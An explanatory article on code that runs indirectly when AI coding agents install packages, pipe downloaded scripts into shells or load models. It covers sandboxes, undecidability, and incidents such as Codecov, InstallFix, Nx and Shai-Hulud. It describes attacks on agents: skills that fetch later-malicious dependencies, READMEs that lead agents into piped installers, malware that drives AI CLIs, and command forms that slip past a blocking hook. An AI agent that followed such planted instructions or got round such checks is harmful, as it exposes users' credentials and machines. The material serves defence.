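# Second-order code: what runs when an AI agent installs packages, downloads scripts or generates programs

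## What code runs besides the command an agent types?

An AI coding agent is a language model that does programming work on a computer, mostly by writing commands for the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. The model can act on the computer only through a harness, a program that passes along the model's commands and can block them. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. The person or automatic filter supervising an agent usually judges the visible command, which is the text of the command or script that a reviewer can read before it runs.

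The command an agent types is often a small part of the code that runs. A short command can start programs whose code appears nowhere in it, such as a script that comes with a downloaded package. This is second-order code. It matters for safety because it can have the same effects as the command itself. An effect is any change or disclosure that a program causes outside itself, such as writing a file or sending data to a server.

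Setting up a project is a common example. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave nine pairings of harness and model the same request, to set up a project the user had just cloned (copied from a code-hosting site). The agent was asked to read the project's files, install everything the project depends on, and check the result by importing the main module. An agent might run `pip install -r requirements.txt` in a Python project or `npm install` in a JavaScript project, and neither command names the packages it installs.

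### From the manifest to the import

Both commands call a package manager, a tool that finds, downloads and installs packages. A package is a bundle of code published under a name and version number for others to reuse. Packages come from a server called a registry, or an index in Python terminology. npm's registry is the largest, with more than 3 million packages in September 2024 (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025, *Pinning Is Futile*).

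The package manager first reads the manifest, the file that lists the packages a project needs (`package.json` for npm, often `requirements.txt` for Python). Only the package manager's own code runs at this step, under the account of the person who started the agent. But the project's author wrote the manifest, which can contain more than package names. For example, a line in `requirements.txt` can make pip fetch packages from a different index, one of the tricks Bagmar and Saraf planted in their test projects.

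The package manager then chooses versions, since manifests often give a range. In npm, the entry `^8.3.5` accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 9.0.0. Both npm and pip choose the newest release that fits. The package manager also installs the packages that each chosen package depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency, and its name appears in neither the command nor the project's manifest. Because authors keep publishing new versions, the same manifest can produce a different set of packages later unless the project keeps a lockfile, which records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package.

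Third-party code can run even at this early point, though it seldom does. According to pip's documentation, when the request names a local folder or a particular source archive, pip uses the project's own build program to find out the package's name and version. With npm, a package fetched from a repository of Git, the version-control tool, could carry a settings file that replaced the Git program with another executable, even if the user had switched off install scripts, according to *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) from GitHub, which owns npm. Version 12 refuses Git dependencies unless the user allows them.

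People commonly think of an install as downloading and unpacking files. The registry sends an archive for each package, and the package manager may compare the archive's hash with one on record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a function that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output (preimage resistance), a second input that gives the same output as a known one (second-preimage resistance), or any two inputs that share an output (collision resistance). A match therefore shows that the file is the one somebody recorded earlier, but not what the file does when it runs.

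The package manager then copies the files into a folder such as `node_modules`. It is still running only its own code, with the user's permission to write files and reach the network. In an ordinary install, someone could first read the packages' code on the machine at this point, but the command does not pause there.

Packages can include install scripts, which are commands that the package manager runs during installation. In npm, these are the `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` entries in a package's manifest. According to npm's documentation page *scripts*, npm passes each entry to the system's shell, so an entry can start any program on the machine. A package with no `preinstall` or `install` entry can also start a compiler if its folder contains a file named `binding.gyp`. Most install scripts exist for ordinary reasons. NodeSource's *Why Installing an npm Package Can Execute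 Code on Your Machine* gives the examples of bcrypt and sharp, libraries that often need to compile C or C++ code for the user's operating system. In Python, pip can install a wheel, a type of package archive, just by copying its files. If the registry offers only source code, pip first builds a wheel from it, and the build runs code that the package's author supplied.

For sixteen years npm ran the install scripts of every package it fetched. Version 12, which became the standard release in July according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), skips a dependency's scripts unless the project's allowlist names that package. A bare `npm install` still runs the `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall` and `prepare` scripts in the project's own manifest. This makes no difference to developers working on their own code, but an agent setting up a freshly cloned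 project is running scripts that a stranger wrote.

In the last stage, the agent checks the setup with a second command that starts Python or Node.js and imports the main module. Importing a module runs it and any packages it imports in turn, all in one process. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Small World with High Risks* that JavaScript has no privilege separation between packages, so a ten-line helper for formatting text can open files and network connections just as the application can. The same is true of Python. Code that npm blocked at installation can therefore still run at import if the package's author also put it in the module.

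### Inherited permissions

All of this code has the same rights because of how operating systems start programs. When one process (a running program) starts another, the new one normally runs under the same user account and gets a copy of the first one's environment variables, the named settings where developers often keep access tokens. For example, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts npm, npm starts another shell for a package's `postinstall` line, and that shell starts a compiler. Without further precautions, each of these processes can read the user's private keys, use the tokens it finds and connect to any server the user can reach. On a build server, they run under the build pipeline's account, which may hold the credentials for publishing the company's software. The one exception in npm is that when the administrator account, root, starts it, npm runs the scripts as the owner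 of the working directory.

A harness can limit a command's rights with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. Child processes inherit the boundary along with the rights. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, in the Codex documentation, lists package managers and test runners among the tools it confines, and Anthropic describes the same behaviour for Claude Code. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Codex applies one in its default mode, which also keeps the network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An install normally needs the network, so somebody has to allow access, and every script that npm starts can then reach the servers allowed for npm.

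Claude Code lets users protect credentials by listing the files and environment variables to withhold from sandboxed commands. For agents that developers host themselves, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping the keys to outside services out of the agent's environment, because code that the agent generates can read any credentials there. It recommends having a proxy add the keys to approved requests instead.

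A user who confirms `npm install` approves a two-word command, but the approval extends to everything that command runs. In Bagmar and Saraf's account, Claude Code shows a preview of the command and asks for approval, while Codex and Copilot CLI run commands without asking if the user started them with the flags for automatic execution. Rules that match a command's text don't cover what the command runs either. Claude Code lets users exempt certain commands from its sandbox and decides by the text of the call, so a script that calls `docker` internally stays in the sandbox even if `docker` is exempt, which is the safer outcome. But if the exemption covers an interpreter or a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the file that the exempt command runs and so execute anything outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's documentation warns.

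### How many authors an install trusts

Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages, using data up to April 2018. They found that a package depended, directly or indirectly, on an average of 79 others, and that an average of 39 maintainers had the right to publish new versions of those dependencies.

He et al. later sampled 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, as of September 2023. The packages had a mean of 66 transitive dependencies but a median of 11, because a minority had very large dependency trees. The projects are closer to what an agent sets up. At the median, a project's manifest listed 11 packages for production use, and these brought in 150 more. A bare `npm install` normally also fetches tools that only developers need. With those included, the medians were 23 listed packages and 848 more brought in.

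In April 2026 Sorger and colleagues installed several thousand of the most-used packages in each of four ecosystems, each in an empty project, and counted the packages that came with them. The averages were about 14 packages for npm, 21 for Maven (Java), 51 for Go and 120 for Cargo, the Rust package manager. The low npm figure is weak evidence that npm's dependency trees have shrunk since 2018, because the most popular packages tend to be basic ones that others build on, as He and colleagues remark, and such packages have few dependencies themselves. The Cargo figure is more useful here because it shows that packages outside JavaScript can also bring in a lot of code written by strangers.

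### Other routes

Second-order code reaches a machine by five common routes, including package installation. The routes differ in who wrote the code and when a reviewer could first read it.

| Route | Typical visible command | Who wrote the code | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package installation | `npm install` | The authors of all the packages, named or not | During the run; earlier only if someone downloads the same versions separately. Ready-made binaries: never as source |
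| Downloaded script | `curl` with its output piped into `bash` | Whoever controls the server | During the run |
| Compilation | `cargo build` or `make` | The project's author and the authors of its dependencies | Before the run for files already on disk; during the run for anything the build fetches |
| Generated code | `python tool.py` | Another program, from data it reads as it runs | During the run, often only in memory |
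| Model file | A line of Python that loads an AI model | Whoever produced the file | Before the run if the code comes as separate Python files; never as source if it sits inside the data |

The second route is a respectable practice. Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) records that Claude Code's own installer for macOS and Linux uses it, with one line that fetches a script with `curl`, a download tool, and feeds it to the shell. The table includes compilation because the compiler is rarely the only program that runs. Projects and their dependencies can include build scripts, which run during compilation to do things like locate a library or write part of the source code. The build then compiles any code they write.

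If an agent saves a script to disk and then runs it, a reviewer can read the script first, so it counts as part of the visible command. But if that script downloads a table and builds another program from its rows, no reviewer can read the second program beforehand, because it does not exist until the script runs.

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but some model file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the objects that held the numbers, and loading the file runs those instructions. They are in a compact binary form that a specialist can decode, as with the ready-made binaries in the first row, but there may be no source text to compare them with.

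The routes can also combine, since an install script can download another script, which can compile a program. Second-order code can also run after the command that brought it has finished. Anthropic warns that a command with unrestricted access to the disk can write to a shell's startup file or put a program where the shell looks for its tools. That code then runs when somebody opens a terminal or types an unrelated command.

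## Why can reading the command not reveal all its effects?

A reviewer cannot work out all of a command's effects by reading it, for two reasons. Some of the code may be missing from what the reviewer reads. Even when all the code is present, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Fetching the code in advance solves only the first problem.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) makes the same distinction for security mechanisms in general. If a mechanism fails because it cannot observe something that matters, every other mechanism limited to the same observations fails too. If it fails because it lacks the computing power to draw the right conclusion from what it observes, a different mechanism might succeed.

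### When the code is missing

The effects of an install command depend on its text and on what remote servers send back while it runs. Write *c* for everything the reviewer can read (the command and the files already on the disk), *r* for the servers' answers, and *f* for the rule that turns the two into effects:

E = f(c, r)

Suppose two worlds differ only in *r*. In both, an agent runs `pip install -r requirements.txt` on an identical file, which names one package without a version. In world A, the newest release on the index is the maintainer's ordinary work. In world B, somebody stole the maintainer's password an hour ago and published a newer release that copies the user's private keys to a server.

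A checker that reads only *c* must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it either allows the theft in world B or blocks a harmless install in world A. Asking the user to decide doesn't help, because the user also sees only *c*. A more capable checker doesn't help either, since a text filter, a language model and an expert with unlimited time all lack *r*.

Reading the command still helps a reviewer estimate the risk. Suppose the registry returns a harmful package with probability *p*, a harmful install does damage *L*, and a harmless one brings benefit *B*. The expected benefit of allowing the command exceeds the expected damage when pL < (1 − p)B. A misspelt package name or an unfamiliar index address raises *p*, and a well-known package lowers it. But reading the command cannot bring *p* to zero, and attackers have an incentive to compromise the packages that reviewers readily approve.

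### When the code is all there

Suppose instead that the reviewer has every line of code that will run, and that the program fetches nothing. The reviewer wants to know whether the program will delete a certain file.

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that, in modern terms, no algorithm can always tell whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit. For example, a checker can determine whether a program stops within 100 steps by simulating 100 steps on every input that the program has time to read.

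Rice's theorem is about the values a program produces, and deleting a file is not a value, so file deletion needs its own proof. That proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If there were such an algorithm, somebody could use it to write a program that takes a program's text, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, this program would stop exactly when the algorithm determined that it doesn't.

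Now suppose that somebody has a perfect deletion checker, which says of any program whether running it deletes `notes.txt`. To find out whether some program *a* stops on input *i*, they write a new program *t*:

```
simulate a on input i, using a pretend disk
delete notes.txt
```

Because *a* runs on a pretend disk, nothing it does can touch the real file. The second line of *t* deletes that file, and *t* reaches that line exactly when *a* stops on *i*. A perfect deletion checker could therefore answer the halting question for any *a* and *i* from the text of *t*, without anyone running it. Turing proved that impossible, so the perfect deletion checker cannot exist.

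The same result holds for data theft if the second line is replaced with one that sends a password to a server. More generally, Hamlen and colleagues state that making sure an arbitrary program never causes a given prohibited event is equivalent to solving the halting problem. Their example is writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts.

A checker can't, in practice, wait for every program to stop or return to an earlier state. Real computers have finite memory, so one or the other must eventually happen, but a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. Even short programs can be hard to predict. A few lines can search for a counterexample to an unsettled conjecture in number theory and delete a file if they find one. A reviewer who could always tell whether such a program deletes the file could settle the conjecture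 by reading the program.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a method that handles every program, always gives an answer, and is always right. Methods that drop any one of these requirements can still be useful. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides, lists restricted systems and conservative approximations as the practical responses.

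A conservative approximation allows some false alarms so that it never misses a real effect, and an analysis with this guarantee is called sound. Static analysis, which draws conclusions about a program from its text without running it, can be sound about deletion if it reports "may delete" whenever it cannot rule deletion out. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a check for whether a program ever stops, which accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects every program that needs 101 steps. A sound analysis is less useful the more harmless programs it rejects. Constructs such as `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, tend to cause many false alarms.

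Restricted languages avoid the problem by leaving out certain operations. If a language has no operation for deleting files and no way to start other programs, no program written in it can delete files. But the restriction has to fit the question. Rice pointed out that his result holds even for primitive recursive functions, whose programs always finish, so banning endless loops doesn't make it possible to decide what a program can produce across all its inputs.

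Proofs about particular programs are also possible. Rice added that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". A ten-line script that renames photographs is usually easy to understand completely, and a more complicated program can come with a proof for a machine to check. An attacker, however, can choose a program that is hard to analyze. A reviewer can refuse everything unclear, but will then also reject legitimate programs that happen to be obscure.

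### What a sound analysis reports for an install

A sound analysis of `pip install -r requirements.txt` has to allow for every answer the index might give. Its report is therefore the union of the effects over all possible answers:

S(c) = ⋃ f(c, r), over every possible r

An install command may fetch a source-only package, and building that package runs its author's code. A report of the command's possible effects must therefore include everything the user's account can do, from deleting files to sending them to any reachable server.

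Because npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts, the report for the install step shrinks to roughly the files npm writes, the requests it sends, and whatever the project's own scripts do. But an import usually follows, and a sound report for that step must again include every possible effect.

The report that the command "may do anything the user can do" is correct, since some answer from the registry could produce each of those effects. It fails as a specification because a specification has to exclude something. Hamlen and colleagues define a security policy as a division of all programs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and every program the user could run satisfies this one. The report is also the same for a popular library and for a package uploaded this morning to steal passwords. It can show that the command needs containing, but it doesn't help a harness choose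 which installs to allow.

### Between review and execution

A reviewer who downloads and reads the packages before the agent runs the command sees only what the registry served at the time of the review. The command's effects depend on what the registry serves when the agent runs it. Even a reviewer who understood the packages perfectly on Monday could therefore miss the effects of running the same command on Tuesday.

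SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* demonstrates this with an agent skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. The example skill offers to format code. Its instructions tell the agent to run `uv run scripts/helper.py` on a file. The uv tool runs Python scripts and installs the packages they need. The script is harmless, but a comment block at the top lists one dependency, a package called `halo4`, with no version number.

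The comment block follows *PEP 723* (Lev, 2023), a Python standard that lets a single-file script list its own dependencies. When the agent runs the command, uv reads the block, creates a temporary environment, downloads the latest `halo4` and starts the script. The attack is hypothetical, since SafeDep's example runs no malicious code. But whoever controls `halo4` can publish a malicious release at any time after the review, and later runs of the skill would download and execute it even though neither the skill nor the command had changed.

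Lev foresaw that a tool reading such a block could install arbitrary code. He proposed that people should review code before running it, and that tools might offer locking. Reviewing the script does not help here, because the reviewer finds only a package name. Neither Lev's text nor the current standard, in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Inline script metadata*, recommends pinning versions, although SafeDep writes that the specification does. Both accept any valid dependency entry, and Lev's example lists the package `rich` without a version.

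According to *Running scripts*, the documentation from uv's developer, Astral, uv creates a lockfile for a script only if somebody runs `uv lock --script`. The script's comment block can also set a date after which uv ignores new releases. Setting that date to the day of the review would have kept out a malicious `halo4` released later. The script's author may leave the date out, in which case a reviewer who wants that protection has to add it.

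Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, conclude that review at installation cannot catch this kind of deferred dependency, because no malicious code exists anywhere when the review takes place. They describe a similar attack without a package registry, in which a skill's instructions tell the agent to download and run code from a web address whose owner can serve harmless code during the review and something else afterwards. They also cite real cases documented by the security firm Snyk, in which skills started out benign and were built to receive a malicious payload once enough people had installed them.

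Skills widen the gap in two ways. Users approve a skill by name rather than approving a particular version of its contents, so a skill keeps its approval after it is modified. And when an agent runs a script that comes with a skill, the model normally receives only the output, so it doesn't read the script's own code unless the agent opens the file separately.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to fix the set of code in advance, for example with a lockfile that records the hash of each package. The registry can then no longer change what runs, and the malicious release in world B fails the hash check. Restricted registries and controlled builds use the same approach. Somebody still has to judge whether the recorded code is safe, and the limits that Rice and Turing found apply to that judgement.

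Code that another program will write during the run cannot be hashed in advance. The remedy is to restrict the code generator to a language in which every program has the property the user wants. This works only if the generator cannot produce code outside that language.

The remaining remedy is to limit what the command and all its descendant processes may do, whatever code they contain. The operating system, or a similar monitor, checks each attempt to open a file or connection and blocks the forbidden ones. It doesn't have to predict what a program will do, so it can enforce a rule such as "never write to the boot sector", even though no static analysis can determine for every program whether it obeys that rule. For example, *SkillSec-Eval and the Lifecycle Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode in OpenAI's Codex that confines file access to the project folder, keeps sensitive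 subfolders such as `.git` read-only, and sends all network traffic from sandboxed processes through a proxy with a list of permitted domains.

The checks that confine a program slow it down, and a monitor that stops it halfway can leave a half-finished job to clean up. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such monitors can enforce limits on access but cannot exactly enforce a rule about where information ends up, only a stricter rule that also blocks harmless runs. One of his examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. That would stop nearly every install, since a package manager reads the manifest and then contacts the registry. A looser rule that permits traffic to the registry lets installs work, but if a permitted server accepts uploads, a malicious script can send stolen files there. Choosing a rule in between requires knowing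 what the code legitimately needs. As Li and colleagues point out, skills do not have to declare this, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough.

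## What happens when a downloaded script is piped into a shell?

Many developer tools publish a one-line installer, and an agent that follows a project's setup instructions will often come across one:

```
curl -fsSL URL | bash
```

The vertical bar, or pipe, feeds whatever `curl` downloads to Bash, a common shell, which runs the text as if somebody were typing it.

`curl` and Bash run at the same time. As the server's response arrives, `curl` passes it to Bash through the pipe, a small buffer in memory. Bash reads until it has a complete command, runs it, and then reads on, so early commands may finish while the server is still sending later ones. Neither program saves the script, so usually no copy remains on the machine after Bash exits.

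### Interrupted downloads

If the connection drops halfway, Bash has already run the first half of the script. An upgrade script might have deleted the old version of a program before fetching the new one. If the connection drops in the middle of a line, Bash runs the part it received, so a line meant to delete `/opt/tool/cache` could end up deleting `/opt`. An agent may not notice the failure, because the exit code (the number that signals success or failure) normally comes from Bash and not from `curl`.

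Installer authors can prevent half-run scripts by putting all the code in a function and calling the function on the last line:

```
main() {
  download_program
  install_program
}
main "$@"
```

Bash must read a function to its closing brace before defining it, and defining it runs none of the commands inside. If the download stops inside the function, Bash reports a syntax error. If it stops just before the last line, which calls the function, Bash defines the function but never runs it. The installer for Tailscale's networking software has this structure and, according to a comment in the script, this guards against truncated downloads. *Wrap installer in a function* (Windisch) made the same change to Docker's installer. *Add wrapping curly braces to ensure that the entire scripts are downloaded* (Harband, 2015) gave nvm, a tool that manages Node.js versions, the same protection by putting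 a pair of braces around the whole script.

The wrapper protects only the installer's own text. On Debian and Ubuntu, Tailscale's script downloads a signing key and a list of package sources, then runs `apt-get install` with administrator rights. Someone who reads the whole script still hasn't seen the code in the packages it installs.

### Why a browser doesn't show what will run

Opening the address in a browser first doesn't guarantee that the user sees the script the shell will run, because the browser and `curl` make separate requests and the server can answer them differently. Each request normally includes the name of the program that sent it and also reveals the sender's network address, so a server can easily send a harmless script to browsers and another one to `curl`. Running `curl` once to read the script and again to execute it has the same weakness.

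A server can sometimes detect that a shell is reading the download. Ferdinand, in *Why `curl | bash` is a dangerous bad habit*, demonstrates this with a harmless server on his own machine. The script it sends begins with `sleep 2`, which waits two seconds, followed by up to 16 megabytes of comment text. If `curl` is only displaying the script, `sleep 2` is just text and the download runs at full speed. If Bash is reading it, Bash waits, the pipe fills up, `curl` can't write any more, and the server can't send more data. In Ferdinand's example runs, the longest delay in sending one piece was 0.01 seconds for a plain download and 1.98 seconds for a piped one. His server treats any delay above 1.2 seconds as a sign of a shell and then sends a different ending.

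The signal is imperfect, since a slow network can cause the same delay. The function wrapper would remove it, because Bash would run nothing until the end of the script, but whoever runs a malicious server also writes the script and can leave the wrapper out. HTTPS doesn't help either, because it only verifies that `curl` has reached the right domain and that nobody altered the data on the way. The domain's owner, or an intruder on its server, can still send anything.

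### Codecov's altered uploader

Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Its customers' build servers ran a script called the Bash Uploader, often downloading a fresh copy each time. In early 2021 an attacker altered the copy that Codecov hosted.

According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the attacker found a storage key in a Docker image (a ready-made bundle of software) that the company had published. The key let the attacker change the script in the cloud storage that served it to customers. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports 108 periods between 31 January and 1 April in which customers received the altered version.

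The attacker had added one line, which sent the address of the customer's code repository and all the environment variables to the attacker's server. The line limited the request to half a second and ignored any error, so the customer's build carried on as usual. Customers had fetched the script from the correct address, over HTTPS.

One customer regularly checked the script's checksum, a hash that a publisher posts so that others can check their copies. On 1 April the customer found that the hash of the downloaded script differed from the one on GitHub and told Codecov. The attacker's key gave access only to the storage, so the checksum on GitHub was still that of the genuine script. Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to do this check. Stinner (2021) reported in *Code coverage on the CI* that the Python project's test runs had been downloading and running the script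 without validating it.

*Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the same dates and says that Codecov notified its customers on 15 April. Codecov advised anyone who had used the uploader in those two months without checking it to replace every credential in their build environment.

### Copied install pages

An attacker can also change the command that people copy, without touching the vendor's server. In March 2026 the security company Push Security described such a campaign and named the technique InstallFix. According to its report, *InstallFix*, attackers cloned Claude Code's installation page almost exactly and bought Google ads that placed the clones above the genuine result. The main difference was the install command, which fetched malware from the attackers' server. Other links on some of the clones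 led to the real site, so a victim could continue without noticing anything wrong.

The malware was Amatera, which steals saved passwords, browser cookies and session tokens. The macOS commands that Push Security published hid the download address in an encoded string, so a user who read the command would not have seen the domain. They also turned off `curl`'s check of the server's certificate. By 16 March there were also clones of the page for NotebookLM, a Google research tool.

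Cohen (2026), in *InstallFix*, a report for the security company Pillar, counted at least 16 clone sites by 10 March. Walton (2026), in *InstallFix*, writing for the security company Expel, attributed 13% of the malware incidents Expel observed that month to the technique. The figure comes from one company, but it suggests that the attack had become routine. Walton doubts that the warnings Apple added to macOS for people who paste commands will help much, because they are aimed at non-developers and Claude Code is a tool for developers.

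The known victims were people, but an agent that searches the web for install instructions could copy a command from the same pages.

### The case for the pipe

In *Is curl|bash insecure?*, Varda (2015) defended the practice, which his own company, Sandstorm, used for its installer. He argued that any installation, including one through a package manager, gives other people's code the user's full rights, and that the pipe only makes this visible. People also download Firefox, Chrome and Rust over HTTPS from the vendor's site.

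Tournoij, a programmer, adds that a user who trusts a vendor enough to run its program has no reason to distrust its install script. Many source packages come with tens of thousands of lines of generated setup code that hardly anyone reads, yet nobody calls compiling those packages malpractice. He applies the same reasoning to servers that send different scripts to different clients, since a vendor who wanted to attack its users could put the malicious code in the program itself.

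Piping a downloaded install script into a shell gives an attacker almost nothing extra if the address is really the vendor's, the connection uses HTTPS, and anyone able to change the script could also change the program it installs.

At Codecov, anyone with the leaked key could change the script while the copy on GitHub stayed clean, so the script was easier to attack than the reviewed source. Customers who downloaded the script for every build were exposed each time, whereas a copy saved in January, before the attack, would have stayed safe. If the vendor offers a signed package, piping the script into a shell instead skips the signature check, and Tournoij himself recommends the package in that case.

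Another exception is when the instructions end in `| sudo bash`, which runs the entire script as the administrator, even if the program it installs will later run as an ordinary user.

InstallFix victims assumed they were dealing with the vendor, Anthropic, but their commands contacted somebody else. Agents weaken that assumption further, because the user may never have chosen the vendor. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a package whose README tells readers to run a piped script "for best performance". An agent setting up the project may follow that instruction, and it may run dozens of commands in a task without anyone reviewing them.

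### A hook that blocks the pipe

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wrote a defence for Claude Code using a hook, a program that the harness starts at a fixed point in its work. His hook runs before every shell command and passes the command to Semgrep, a code search tool. Semgrep parses the command into a syntax tree to find which programs it calls and how pipes connect them. If `curl` or `wget` (another download program) feeds one of ten listed shells, the hook blocks the command and tells the agent to download the script, inspect it and then execute it.

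Searching the command's text for `| bash` would be simpler, but Monperrus argues that it fails in practice, whereas a rule about the syntax tree works regardless of options, quotation marks and line breaks. He tested seven commands, with these results (`URL` stands for a script's address):

```
curl -fsSL URL | bash              blocked
wget -qO- URL | bash               blocked
curl URL | sh                      blocked
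curl URL | zsh                     blocked
wget URL -O - | bash               blocked
curl URL -o /tmp/install.sh        allowed
echo hello                         allowed
```

The tests show that the rule recognises the plain forms of the pattern. They don't include `curl URL | sudo bash`, where the program after the pipe is `sudo` and not a shell, or `bash <(curl -s URL)`, the form in Codecov's instructions, which passes the download to Bash without a pipe. Judging by its text, the rule would miss both.

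The hook also checks only the commands the agent issues, so it misses a pipe run by a package's own code. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spreads through npm packages, starts a piped installer as one of its steps, according to the June 2026 blog post *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision*.

Monperrus notes a simpler limit, which is that the hook allows an agent to download the script with one command and run it with the next. He sees some improvement in this, because the agent or a person can read the saved file before it runs. But the file still contains untrusted code.

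### What a saved copy, a checksum and a signature add

Saving a script before running it means that the file someone reads is the file that runs. A server can still send a malicious script, but it can't send a clean one to the reader and a different one to the shell. If the download breaks off, `curl` reports the failure before any of the script has run. Investigators also have a copy to examine after an incident. Docker's instructions for its installer use one command to save the script and another to run it.

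A saved copy helps only if the reader recognises the problem. The malicious code in Codecov's uploader script was on line 525, and it used `curl` to send data out, as an uploader normally does.

A checksum shows whether the file matches the one the publisher listed, so the reader doesn't have to make that judgement. Checking it would have caught Codecov's altered script on any day of the attack. This works only if an attacker who can change the script cannot also change the checksum, so a checksum on the same server as the script adds little. *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) gives Codecov's customers a procedure that saves the script, reads its version number, and compares the file with the checksums for that version on GitHub. Because the version number comes from the file being tested, an attacker could still serve an older genuine release with a known flaw. Customers could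 prevent that by recording the expected hash themselves, as a lockfile does for packages.

A publisher signs each release with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who takes over every server the publisher has, including the one with the checksums, can't forge a signature without the private key. Users also need to get the public key only once, rather than a new checksum for each release. Codecov replaced the Bash Uploader with a signed program and shut the old script down on 1 February 2022.

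The public key has to reach the user by a separate route. Varda warned against fetching it from the developer's own server, since an intruder there could replace the key along with the software. The InstallFix attackers could likewise put their own key on a cloned page, and their malware would then pass the check. A valid signature also doesn't show that a release is current. Sandstorm's installer rejected any release more than a month old, so that an attacker could not pass off an old version with known flaws as the latest.

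## What runs when a package is installed, and what changes when install scripts are blocked?

A package manager avoids some of the weaknesses of the piped script. It saves each archive before running anything in it, and it can compare the archive with a recorded hash. But a package author's code can still start running on the user's machine when the package is installed, when a program imports it, or when a program calls one of its functions. Attackers have used all three since August 2025, and blocking install scripts only stops code that starts during the install.

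### Install scripts in npm

npm runs each package's `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` commands in that order. According to npm's documentation, each command starts in the package's own folder, so a short one such as `node setup.js` can run a large program from the archive. A command that ends with an error aborts the install. Otherwise the install continues, and the user has little reason to notice that the command ran.

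If a package includes a build description named `binding.gyp`, npm compiles the package with a tool called `node-gyp`, even if the manifest lists no install scripts. The build description can name commands for the build to run, and a scanner that only looks for install scripts in manifests misses them.

When npm installs a package from a Git repository, it can also run the package's `prepare` script, which usually turns the source into publishable code. npm first installs the package's development dependencies, so one Git dependency can bring in a second set of packages that the finished program never needs.

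npm's documentation advises authors against most of this. The only valid use it gives for `preinstall` and `install` scripts is compilation that has to happen on the target machine.

### Wheels and startup files in Python

When pip installs a Python package, it runs the package's own code only if it has to build the package from a source distribution instead of unpacking a ready-made wheel. Robert, who compared install-time execution across eight package systems in 2026, thinks wheels have largely solved this problem on PyPI, Python's main index. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source distributions.

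A wheel can still cause its code to run soon after installation. Python keeps installed packages in a folder called `site-packages`, and each time it starts it reads any file there whose name ends in `.pth`. These files normally add folders to the list that Python searches for modules, but Python also executes any line that begins with `import`, including any further statements after a semicolon. According to Python's *note about the intended use of code in .pth files* (2019), such a line runs at every start, whether or not the program uses the package.

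Python's developers are phasing this out. PEP 829, the proposal for the change, describes the executed lines as a side effect of the implementation that opens a broad attack surface. The documentation for Python 3.15 deprecates them, and version 3.18 will ignore them. Version 3.15 also adds `.start` files, which name functions for Python to call at startup, so packages still have a supported way to run code in programs that never import them. When the Steering Council, which governs the language, accepted PEP 829, it asked for the text to acknowledge that the change narrows one route of attack but does not materially alter the broader threat.

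### What attackers did with install scripts

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about 6 million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) whose title contained shell commands. An automated check ran those commands when it printed the title, and the attackers went on to steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm. Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, says just over five.

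The malicious `postinstall` script searched the machine for keys, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. It also tried to start any AI command-line tools on the machine, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools this way. An agent that installed Nx that evening could have started a second agent, carrying out the attackers' search under the same user's account.

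Three weeks later the first version of the Shai-Hulud worm showed that install scripts could make an attack spread by itself. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) counts over 500 compromised packages. The worm searched each infected machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as the machine's developer and published new versions of their packages with its own code added. Anyone who installed one of those versions could spread the worm further. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, lists `postinstall` abuse as one contributor to the attack. A second wave in November reached more than 600 packages, according to Snyk, including releases from Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

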